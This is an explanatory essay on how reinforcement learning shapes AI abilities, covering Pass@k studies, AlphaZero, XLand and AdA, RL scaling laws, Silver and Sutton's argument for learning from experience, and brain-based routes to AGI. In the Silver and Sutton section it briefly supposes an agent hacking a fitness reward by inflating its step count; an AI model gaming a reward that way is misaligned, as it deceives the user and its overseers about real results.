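In these studies, models improved most under the rules they had trained on, and results elsewhere ranged from modest gains to clear losses. The models had between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. Frontier labs do not publish the size of their models, but DeepSeek's largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 50 times as many as the largest model in these studies. Frontier developers also train on thousands of environments rather than a handful. Larger models and more environments could both improve transfer, and Meta's results with Muse Spark suggest that frontier models improve on some tasks they have not practised. But Xi and colleagues found almost no difference in transfer between their 3-billion and 7-billion models, and that range is too small to predict results at a trillion parameters. The small experiments are therefore better evidence about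 which kinds of training help than about how well frontier models' skills carry over.

### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

How far practice can carry a model also depends on what RL changes. If RL only makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, it will not prepare the model for a job that requires something new. Researchers test this with Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

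$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

When $k$ is high, a model can score well with even a small chance of solving each problem. In this invented example with two problems, RL makes the model much better on a single attempt but worse over 256 attempts.

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average Pass@1 | Average Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

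Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RL. The RL versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell steadily.

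A base model with 128 attempts might guess some answers correctly, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions. They saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing almost never works because the code has to pass every test. On the only two problems they checked for this, the base model already assigned high probability to the solutions written by the RL version.

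Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL helps a model find correct solutions more efficiently but does not give it new ways to reason. Distillation did expand the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried, because it had learned from a stronger model. However, their RL models were small and were trained mostly on self-contained questions. The researchers suggested that longer training or interaction with an environment over many steps might produce new abilities.

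The ProRL project (2025) tested longer training and reported that it broadened the range of problems a model could solve. The gains came mainly on tasks where the base model rarely succeeded, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found on BoxNet. Cheng and colleagues also found that the training data mattered. Qwen3's coverage of a set of programming-contest problems changed in opposite directions depending on whether it trained on mathematics alone or on mathematics with some programming problems added.

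Cheng and colleagues use their simplified model of RL to explain both the narrowing and the broadening. In this model, an attempt succeeds whenever it uses a valid strategy, and RL can suppress strategies that other problems need. Suppose RL eliminates every valid strategy on at least 20% of the problems in a test, and the base model's chance of picking a valid strategy exceeds 0.29% on at least 95% of the problems in that test. They prove that the base model's Pass@1024 is then more than 10 points higher than the RL-trained model's.

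Coverage can rise in the same way. A strategy that the base model uses once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts. If RL makes it a hundred times as common, it is almost certain to appear. Measured coverage then grows even though the base model already had the strategy. A higher Pass@k therefore does not prove that RL created an ability, nor does a lower one prove that RL cannot create any. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. The dispute is therefore partly about how rare a skill must be in the base model for RL to count as having created it.

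*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) adds a teacher to the training procedure. It uses repeated attempts to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance on them, and then uses RL to make the new problem-solving methods reliable. This raised both Pass@1 and Pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The result does not necessarily contradict Yue and colleagues' account, since the new methods came from the teacher and RL consolidated them.

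On long jobs, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. If a job has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one job in 38,000. If practice raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will finish 37% of them. The model could already do every step, but it was too unreliable for an employer to use for the whole job. RL can therefore greatly extend what a model can do in any field where pretraining has given it the basic skills. If the model can't do some essential step, the developer needs a teacher, better pretraining or a lot of luck in exploration.

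### Uneven results at work

Outsiders cannot repeat these training experiments on frontier models, so the closest substitute is evidence of how those models perform at work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how its coding agents performed on the company's own AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents over those months, so the increase is not a reliable measure of how much the agents' ability improved.

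Success rates varied more by type of work than by length of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. This 54-point gap is about five times the October gap between the two task lengths, though the types of work may also differ in how long they take.

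Ease of scoring is a poor explanation for this pair, even though RL works best where a program can check the result. Much of what matters in serving code is easy to measure, namely whether the new code gives the same outputs as the old and produces them faster. Moonshot already scores Kimi K3's programs for graphics chips in much this way. Monitoring is harder to score in at least one respect, because an agent that stops a run early may prevent the failure that would have shown the decision was right.

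Differences in the work better explain the gap. An agent monitoring a run mostly reads charts and logs and has to notice when something looks wrong. An agent writing serving code has to change a large private system whose conventions appear in no public dataset, and a mistake in one part can break another. Some faults may also appear only when the code runs on many machines under real traffic, which a sandbox cannot easily reproduce. In that case, scoring would still matter, but the hard part would be building a realistic test rather than judging the result.

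OpenAI's figures do not show which of these explanations is right, because they do not compare tasks of equal length and familiarity that differ only in how easily a program can check them. OpenAI also has not said which of these tasks resemble the ones its models practised, so a success rate of 79% could reflect transfer to new work or a lot of practice at monitoring.

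## Reinforcement learning without human data

Most labs pretrain a model before reinforcement learning because a random network almost never earns a reward on a hard task. A few researchers want to skip pretraining. They think a model trained on human writing will struggle to get far beyond human knowledge, and that a system learning only from its own attempts would not have this limit. Most of their evidence comes from games.

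### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its network takes a position $s$ and produces a probability $P(s,a)$ for each legal move $a$, along with an estimate $v$ of the game's result. Before choosing a move, the program searches through possible continuations. At each position in the search, it follows the move with the highest value of

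$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average result the search has found after move $a$ in position $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried the move, $N(s)$ is the number of times it has visited the position, and $c$ is a constant. A move gets a large bonus if the network gives it a high probability but the search has barely tried it, and the bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move.

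AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations for every move in training. Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 10%, but the search keeps finding that it wins and spends 400 of its 800 visits on it. Training then moves the network's probability towards 50%. It does this by lowering

$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log P(s,a),$$

where $z$ is the final result of the game and $\pi(a)$ is the share of visits that went to move $a$. (The full formula also penalises large weights.) The network learns to see at a glance what it previously had to search for, and the next search starts from better guesses. Each position also supplies a target for every legal move, which is much more information than a single pass or fail at the end of a rollout.

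In chess, AlphaZero trained for nine hours on about 5,000 of Google's AI chips and played 44 million games. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

This method depends on perfect rules. The search needs the exact position that follows each move, and the rules determine who won, so the program has no flawed verifier to exploit. The practice game is also identical to the real one. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its own model of what follows each move, but it still needed millions of games with exact scoring. A company negotiating a merger cannot replay the negotiation millions of times, and it may not know for years whether it got a good deal.

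### Agents that practised on millions of generated tasks

AlphaZero had to train separately for each game. DeepMind's XLand project (2021) tried to produce a more general player by training agents on generated games. A program combined terrain, objects and goals into three-dimensional tasks for one or more players, such as holding a purple sphere while keeping an opponent away from a yellow one. The agents started with random network weights and saw the world through a simulated camera. The training system kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent, and each generation of agents learned partly from the one before.

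Each agent in the last generation practised on 3.4 million different tasks over 200 billion steps. The agents earned at least some reward on almost every generated test task, except a few that even people could not do. Thirty minutes of extra training clearly improved their results on some difficult new tasks, while an agent starting from scratch learned nothing. But earning some reward is a low standard, and the agents often met it by moving objects around until they happened to satisfy the goal.

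AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, followed in 2023. DeepMind added hidden rules to XLand, so that touching two objects together might turn them into a third. The agent got several attempts at the same task and could remember the earlier ones. Training rewarded the total over all $K$ attempts,

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k\Big],$$

so it paid to experiment early. For example, an agent that needs a purple cube can spend the first attempt finding out which objects combine to make one, then make it immediately in the next. AdA's weights stay fixed while it does this, because everything it learns about the new task is in its memory. On 30 hand-designed tasks that it had not trained on, AdA improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players did.

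This is the best evidence that from-scratch RL can produce fast learning as well as fixed skills. But the test tasks had the same physics as the training tasks, and their hidden rules were new combinations of a familiar kind of rule. XLand also has nothing that would teach an agent unrelated skills, such as reading a contract.

DeepMind's later agents for three-dimensional worlds still trained in varied environments but no longer learned from scratch. SIMA (2024) learned from recordings of people playing commercial video games. SIMA 2 (2025) is built on Gemini, so it starts with what Gemini learned from human data, and it can practise in worlds generated by Genie 3. Academic researchers continued to train agents from scratch in smaller, faster environments, including a two-dimensional version of XLand.

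### How far more experience goes

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a Google DeepMind study from October 2026, measured how much agents trained from scratch improve with more compute. It covers two games that generate new levels automatically: Starpilot, a spaceship shooter, and Craftax, a survival game with crafting, fighting and a series of dungeon floors. Raw game scores rose too unevenly to predict, so the researchers used Elo, the rating system from chess. They gave two agents the same 1,024 levels and counted each level as a win for the agent with the higher score.

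In Craftax, the rating followed

$$\text{Elo}(C) = 224\log_{10}C - 1987,$$

where $C$ is the number of operations used in training. A gain of 224 points means that the stronger agent wins about 78% of the time. The best use of ten times as much compute was to make the network about 2.7 times as large and give it 3.7 times as much experience.

The researchers fitted this law to runs of up to $10^{17}$ operations and then trained an agent with $10^{19}$. It scored 54.0% on the Craftax benchmark, compared with a previous best of 20.6%, but it used 135 billion frames of play, while the previous best used 4 billion. A person taking one action per second would need about 4,300 years to play that many frames. The agent's rating was 81 points below the forecast. From $10^{18}$ to $10^{19}$ operations, the best rating rose by about 100 points, less than half of what the law predicts, though a single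 tenfold increase is too little to show that progress was levelling off.

More compute did not always favour the larger network. Craftax agents first learned to fight, then stopped fighting as they learned to enter the dungeon, which earns more reward. They could enter its first level without fighting. Replacing one skill with another did not require a larger network, and for a while a smaller one did better because it could be trained on more frames with the same compute. The researchers doubt that one scaling law will fit every environment. The loss of earlier skills is a problem for anyone hoping to develop general intelligence from many rewards, because an easy reward can lead an agent to abandon skills it will need later.

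The largest run used about a millionth of the compute that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro probably needed for pretraining, so it provides little evidence about how from-scratch RL would perform with a frontier lab's compute.

### The argument that human data sets a ceiling

David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton made the general case for experience in 2025. The argument of Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, has three premises:

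1. Human data is finite. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have used most of the sources that could still improve a strong model, or soon will.
2. Human data holds a learner near the level of human knowledge. It cannot contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered.
3. Experience has neither limit. A stronger agent tries harder things, so the data it generates improves as it does.

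Silver and Sutton conclude that superhuman agents will have to learn mostly from experience. They want agents that keep learning over months or years, act directly on the world, and receive rewards based on the results of their actions. They compare this to judging a cake, which a person who eats it can do better than an expert who reads the recipe. If a user asked for help with fitness, the system might build a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust it when the user complains. An agent could still hack this reward, for instance by finding a way to inflate the step count, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the adjustments are not guaranteed to work.

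The first premise is broadly right about public text, though developers can still reuse or synthesise data. The third is right wherever an agent can practise using few resources and find out how well it did. Most of the dispute is about the second premise, which combines several claims.

Human ratings can hold a learner back. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. A human rater would probably have marked the move down, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. This version of AlphaGo had begun by imitating human games, but that did not prevent it from finding the move.

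A more direct test in Go compares AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human data, with AlphaGo Master, which had the same kind of network and learning algorithm but started from human games. DeepMind gave Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 and Master 4,858. Starting from human data may have made Master weaker, but it still won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Huang and Lin credit the removal of human data with a much larger gain, from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. Their comparison is misleading because Zero also had a much better network than the program rated at about 3,700.

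A model trained only to imitate people can outperform them. In 2024, researchers trained a transformer on chess games by players rated no higher than 1,000, and it reached about 1,500 when they made it choose its most probable moves. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most common move is often better than the move any one of them would play. This averaging cannot help much when everyone makes the same mistake, which is where Silver and Sutton's argument is strongest. For example, a model trained only on the physics of 300 years ago could not discover quantum mechanics without new observations.

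### Open problems solved in 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Under the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line, which has precise consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers.

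AI had already made progress on related problems. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis but had found a new result about the function's zeros. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered the proof of a weaker statement, that the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. Human experts had worked through and understood the proof.

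These results refute the strongest form of the second premise, since models that began with human text have now proved things no human had managed to prove. They also show how useful that text was. According to Alpöge, the proof derives from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a similar problem decades ago. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A system without human data would have had to reinvent that mathematics or find another way.

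Outsiders cannot tell how much RL contributed to Claude's mathematics because Anthropic has not published an ablation comparing results with and without it. Lean suits RL because it accepts correct proofs and rejects wrong ones almost without error. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which together with a geometry program reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, is better documented. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more through RL. People also wrote many of the problems it practised on, which another model had translated into Lean.

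| System | What people supplied | How it practised | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules | Self-play | The rules |
| AlphaGo Master | The rules, human games and some hand-designed features | Self-play | The rules |
| AdA | A simulated world and a set of possible goals | Generated tasks | A program that checks the goal |
| AlphaProof | Problems and about 100,000 proofs | 100 million generated proofs | A proof checker |
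| Claude, on the Riemann hypothesis | Very large datasets and Alpöge's guidance | RL of undisclosed extent | A proof checker |

Silver and Sutton did not rule out such results. They wrote that imitation "in isolation" was unlikely to reach superhuman intelligence, and they counted AlphaProof as an early success for learning from experience. None of the 2026 proofs is known to come from a model trained by imitation alone. On this reading, their argument supports adding RL to pretraining, which the frontier labs already do, but gives no reason to leave pretraining out.

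They could also point out that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude and chose the setting in which the proof worked. That objection applies less to other results. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. A stronger objection is that mathematical work can be checked almost perfectly, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow before checking a result. The 2026 proofs show that human data does not limit a learner that can check its work, but this is less certain in fields where checking is slow or subjective.

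### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's new company, the London-based Ineffable Intelligence, goes further than the essay he wrote with Sutton. It wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge, from basic movement to new science, through its own experience. Huang and Lin, whose firm co-led the company's first funding round, sum up the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." They say the agent would learn in "a world built to teach it", but do not describe that world or what would count as a reward in it.

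Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed round ever in Europe, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Four of the six new cofounders are former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's. In June, the company signed a deal to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google Cloud, according to Adshead (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*.

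It has not yet shown a superlearner. Huang and Lin offer no result from one, and their evidence consists of Silver's earlier successes, some of which used human data. AlphaProof started with human proofs. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that three of the new cofounders worked on, first learned to imitate human games, and its developers found that it did much worse without them. StarCraft has far more possible actions than Go, so a random player rarely finds a good strategy, and this problem would be worse in an open-ended world.

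A further difficulty for AGI is that much expert work consists of knowing what people have decided. A superlearner might rediscover the laws of motion in a good enough simulation, but not Florida's tax code, because legislators could have written a different one. The same is true of English vocabulary, accounting standards and the conventions of a private codebase. Ineffable could give the agent books and people to interact with, and Silver and Sutton say that human interaction can be part of experience. The agent would then be learning from human data, though it would read to achieve its goals rather than to predict the next word.

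This difficulty is less serious for a system that only has to make discoveries. A system that designed better batteries would be extremely valuable even if it knew no law, and Ineffable's stated aim is to build superintelligence rather than to automate ordinary professional work. Such a system could also discover useful ideas that models trained on human writing are less likely to find. The 2026 proofs don't rule this out, because nobody has given a system trained from scratch comparable resources to do mathematics.

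### A world too big to simulate

Sutton has taken a different direction from his former student. In July 2026 he and Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab (Cole, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). They also reject large human datasets as the basis of intelligence, but they do not want to replace them with a simulator. Their reason is that the world is far too complex for any agent to learn in advance, an idea they call the big world hypothesis.

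An agent is a small part of a world that also contains other agents as complicated as itself, so it cannot store the best action for every situation it might meet. It has to rely on approximations and keep correcting them, because one that works in one place or year may fail in the next. A simulator is also much smaller than the world, so an agent that has mastered one still has most of its learning to do. The two founders call synthetic data "a big mistake" for similar reasons in their interview with Sequoia Capital.

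An agent does not necessarily need to keep learning just because its world is large. Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions, far more than any network could memorise, but AlphaZero played superbly with fixed weights because a few patterns cover most of what matters. Later work on Go, however, gives Sutton and Javed some support. Researchers trained an attacker against KataGo, a superhuman program that also learned by self-play, and found an odd way of surrounding stones that KataGo misjudged. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, and a strong amateur who learned the technique won 14 of 15 games against a top program. Even in a small world with unchanging rules, millions of practice games had not removed this weakness, and a program with fixed weights would keep making the same mistake.

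Learning in the real world is slow. Silver and Sutton concede that a drug trial takes time, however capable the agent that designed it. AlphaZero's 44 million games would take about 5,000 years if played one at a time at an hour each. An agent that learns from a single stream of real events therefore has to learn much more from each one than today's RL agents do. Oak Lab wants algorithms that learn from data as it arrives, without storing or replaying it. It hopes eventually to run a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts, which is roughly the power a human brain uses, whereas a single data-centre chip can use more than 600 watts.

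In 2025, Sutton and Silver wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation, but Sutton now thinks new science is needed. When he announced Oak Lab, he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said the field needed "fundamentally new ideas". The company is at its earliest stages. Its candidate ideas include continual backpropagation, a method for keeping a network able to learn.

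If the big world hypothesis is right, it is a stronger objection to Ineffable's plan than to pretraining. A simulator contains only what its builders put in, while human text records what people have learned from the real world over centuries, including facts no builder would think to add. The hypothesis does give developers a good reason to let a model keep learning after release, but they could do this with a model already pretrained on internet text.

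## The brain's learning system as a design for AI

Like Sutton, Steven Byrnes expects AGI to learn from its own experience instead of imitating human writing. He thinks it will use the same kind of learning algorithm as the human brain, though neuroscientists have not yet worked out what that algorithm is. Designers who want to copy the brain start from what its parts seem to do.

### The parts and their jobs

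Byrnes's essay *My computational framework for the brain* divides the brain into two subsystems, which he later named the learning and steering subsystems. The first learns over a lifetime and consists of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, and structures that support it, such as the hippocampus and parts of the basal ganglia. The second supplies innate reactions and drives. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, describes a similar division in *How to evolve a brain* (2022), though he calls his account "mostly pure speculation".

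| Part | Its likely job | What trains it | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | Models the world and predicts what comes next | Errors in its predictions | Pretraining |
| Basal ganglia and dopamine | Learn which situations and actions lead to reward | The gap between expected and actual reward | Reinforcement learning |
| Hypothalamus and brainstem | Keep the body alive and supply drives and reflexes | Mostly evolution | A reward function |
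| Hippocampus | Stores particular events and places quickly | Single experiences | The text in a model's context |

The cortex seems to learn by prediction. In a model from the University of Oxford, sensory signals enter the cortex at layer 4, and neurons in layers 2 and 3 predict what will happen next, such as an apple falling from a thin branch. Layer 5 carries the actual sensory input, and the circuit learns from the difference between the prediction and that input. Pretraining works on the same principle. The model is evidence that cortical layers could learn this way, but recordings have not settled whether they do. In a related theory called predictive coding, each level of the cortex passes upward only what it failed to predict. Fellous and colleagues call this theory influential but still contested.

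Prediction alone doesn't make a system prefer food to poison. In animals, that preference comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which keep temperature, blood sugar and other quantities near fixed targets. Millidge proposes that reward depends on how close the body is to those targets, so bread would be more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one. An AI designer has to write a reward function to create such preferences, without a body's needs to base it on.

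The hippocampus stores new events after a single experience. In 1953, a surgeon removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus, on both sides of the brain, to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could still hold a conversation and remember his childhood, and he got better with practice at tracing shapes in a mirror. But he could no longer form lasting memories of new events, including the practice sessions. Quanta Magazine (2022) reports that some neuroscientists now use transformers to model how the brain organises places and memories.

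Any such list of parts is provisional. The cerebellum holds about 70 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet Millidge admits he does not really understand what it is for. It seems to help with smooth movement. A few people born without one still learned to walk and talk, though late and unsteadily, so an AGI might not need a counterpart.

Millidge explains how the parts could work together by imagining the order in which they evolved. A worm relies on reflexes to touch and smell. An animal with eyes receives patterns that its reflex circuits can't interpret, but it can learn which patterns tend to come just before a reflex fires. If a rustle in the bushes preceded an attack, the rustle alone can later make the animal run. The basal ganglia then add a critic, a circuit that estimates whether running leaves the body better off. The cortex comes last and feeds richer patterns into the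 same older circuits, so it could expand without a redesign of everything beneath it.

This arrangement resembles the frontier labs' recipe of training a large predictive model and then applying RL, but the brain's parts all learn together throughout life. Another difference is that RL on a language model changes the weights learned in pretraining, while in Millidge's account the basal ganglia mostly learn to use the output of the cortex, which keeps training itself by prediction.

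### Dopamine and the temporal-difference error

Temporal-difference learning gives every situation $s$ a value $V(s)$, a prediction of the reward still to come. When an agent moves from situation $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and receives the reward $r_{t+1}$, it calculates the error

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent adds a fraction of the error to $V(s_t)$, which raises it when things are going better than predicted (a positive error) and lowers it when they are going worse. The agent can learn before the final outcome, because an improvement in its prospects already produces an error.

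Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a monkey gets a sip of juice shortly afterwards. The juice is worth 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each trial corrects half of the error. The monkey cannot foresee the light, so the value of the time before it stays near zero. By the second trial, the light has a value of 0.5. The error is then 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 when the light comes on, and 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 when the juice arrives.

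| Trial | Value of the light | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.45 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.68 | +0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | +0.9 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | 1 | +0.9 | −1 |

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. At first, the neurons fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted juice, the neurons fired the burst at the cue and did not respond to the juice. If the researchers withheld the juice, firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due. Nothing happened to the monkey at that moment, so the drop must reflect a prediction.

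Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) activated dopamine neurons in rats just as an expected reward arrived, when there would normally be no error. The rats then learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. But Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) found that dopamine activity in mice fitted better with a rival theory, in which the animal looks back from a reward to find its cause.

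Stored values also cannot explain everything that animals do. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) taught rats that a lever appeared just before a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time in their lives. The rats went straight to the lever, even though they had not tasted the salt since the craving began. An agent that had only stored a low value for the lever would have stayed away. The rats must have combined a memory of what followed the lever with a new bodily need, so a designer who copied only the dopamine system would miss an important part of how animals choose.

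RL therefore belongs to both routes, although the brain and the frontier labs use different versions. DeepSeek's GRPO compares attempts at the same task instead of using a learned value function. An animal cannot repeat an encounter with a predator from the same starting position, so it needs a learned prediction to judge a single experience. AlphaZero's estimate of who will win is closer to the brain's method. Developers who want agents to learn from a continuous stream of real events may have to return to a similar kind of learned prediction.

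### The human brain as an existence proof

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the brain's algorithm is a better route to AGI than today's models. The argument has four steps:

1. One brain design invented farming, science, computers and billion-dollar companies, though it evolved in a world that had none of them.
2. A fairly small genome specifies this design.
3. A fairly simple general learning algorithm therefore exists, probably in the cortex.
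4. Language models lack this algorithm, and further training of the current kinds will not supply it.

If Byrnes is right, building an environment for every skill is a slow substitute for a missing ability. He gives the example of running a restaurant. A developer might collect emails and files from successful owners, or build a simulated restaurant for RL, but no human owner ever needed either. One critic replied that people also go to school, and that it hardly matters how an AI learns a job if it can create its own training quickly and cheaply. Byrnes accepts this if the training is quick and cheap, but points out that suitable data often doesn't exist. The evidence on environments so far mostly supports him. AI agents can build thousands of them, but many are faulty, and small models transfer few skills from one environment to another.

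Human achievement is also weaker evidence of what a single brain can do than it seems. People much like us lived for roughly 300,000 years and began farming only about 12,000 years ago, so the same brain design went without farming for about 96% of its history. Climate may explain part of the delay, but science and business also depend on writing, schools and tools that earlier generations left behind. Byrnes can fairly reply that groups of people created all of this without help from any cleverer species, but the existence proof is then about a large population of brains over many generations. A single brain-like AI starting from nothing might be no more capable than a person raised alone.

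### What a small genome can prove

The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes of information. In *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), Millidge estimates that the cortex has about 16 trillion connections. Even if all our DNA described the cortex, it would supply only one bit for every 2,700 connections. The genome can therefore specify only how to grow a brain and how that brain learns, not the individual connections that an adult uses to speak French or read a balance sheet.

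Influences outside the genome probably do not add enough to make the brain's learning algorithm very complicated. Some critics object that DNA needs a living cell to read it, that the chemistry of a growing embryo adds order that no gene specifies, and that a child also gets years of language and teaching. But the cell's machinery builds livers as well as brains, so little of it can be specific to intelligence, and lessons are data the algorithm learns from rather than part of it.

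The genome's size limit is a weaker argument for a simple learning algorithm than it looks. A 750-megabyte program would have nearly 19 million lines of 40 characters. Most DNA has other functions or none, but even a thousandth of the total could hold almost 19,000 lines. An algorithm of that length could contain hundreds of separate tricks.

Byrnes has better evidence from the cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers. In a study published in 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could use the rewired region to see, though less sharply than normal. This suggests that different parts of the cortex run much the same algorithm and specialise according to their input. Byrnes also notes that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees.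 Millidge adds that the human brain has about as many neurons as its size would predict for a primate. Our ancestors may therefore have gained much of their intelligence by enlarging a design that already worked, which supports scaling up AI systems as much as it supports copying the brain.

But animals also had to survive at every stage of evolution, so each change had to work immediately. This process is more likely to produce many useful additions than one elegant idea, though one of those additions might still matter far more than the rest.

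A short recipe can still be very hard to find, just as a 20-digit password is short but practically impossible to guess. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, across enormous numbers of animals, to produce the human genome. Modern language models also have a short recipe that took many years of research to find. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Byrnes's essay, estimated that a 30-page guide could convey the core of it. The genome's small size is therefore no reason to prefer the brain's algorithm to the transformer's.

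### Do transformers already do what the cortex does?

Byrnes's whole argument depends on his claim that language models cannot reach superintelligence, but he says he will not defend that claim in the essay. Millidge is the critic best placed to dispute it. He has written that AI models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex", and one of Byrnes's readers quotes this remark against Byrnes. *The neuroscience of transformers* (2026) makes a more detailed comparison, mapping the transformer's parts onto the circuits of the cortex.

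Millidge also estimates that the brain's language areas, which he puts at about 6% of the human cortex, have 400 billion to 700 billion connections. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, had a similar number of parameters, 540 billion. He judged its language skill to be roughly human, which would suggest that a parameter in a transformer contributes about as much as a connection in the brain.

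The comparison fails for vision. By the same method, the human visual system has three to five trillion connections, but image models in 2022 already worked well with at most 12 billion parameters. Either vision takes far fewer parameters in AI, or the brain's visual system does much more than recognise and draw pictures. Millidge warns that his figures could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100, so the match for language may be a coincidence.

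A language model's internal activity also helps predict activity in the language areas of a person's brain as they read the same text. This is only modest evidence that the model and the brain share a learning algorithm, because two systems that learned to predict similar sentences would probably develop some of the same patterns even if they learned by very different methods.

The cortex and the transformer probably learn in different ways. Language models use backpropagation, which sends error signals backwards through the network to work out how each weight contributed to a mistake. A real neuron has no known way to send such signals back through the same connections. Millidge thinks the brain probably uses some other method, but says we have very little idea what it is. The two systems may therefore both learn to predict without sharing the algorithm that Byrnes is looking for.

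Other designs, such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, now match the transformer without clearly beating it. They read text one token at a time and carry forward a compressed summary of what came before. The reader who quoted Millidge argues that if such different networks perform alike, most progress comes from scale and there may be no secret design to find. But these networks all learn from the same kind of text by the same method, so they may share a limit that a different learning algorithm would not have. Architecture has mattered in the past. Byrnes points out that the LSTM, an older network, improved along a different curve from the transformer as researchers added resources.

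Byrnes thinks the key difference between language models and people is imitation. A language model that sees people write something in a certain context becomes more likely to write it there, whereas a person who hears an odd remark may try to make sense of it. He also cites deaf children in Nicaragua who had no common language until new schools brought them together and they created Nicaraguan Sign Language, complete with grammar. A language model trained on data with no grammar would not invent any.

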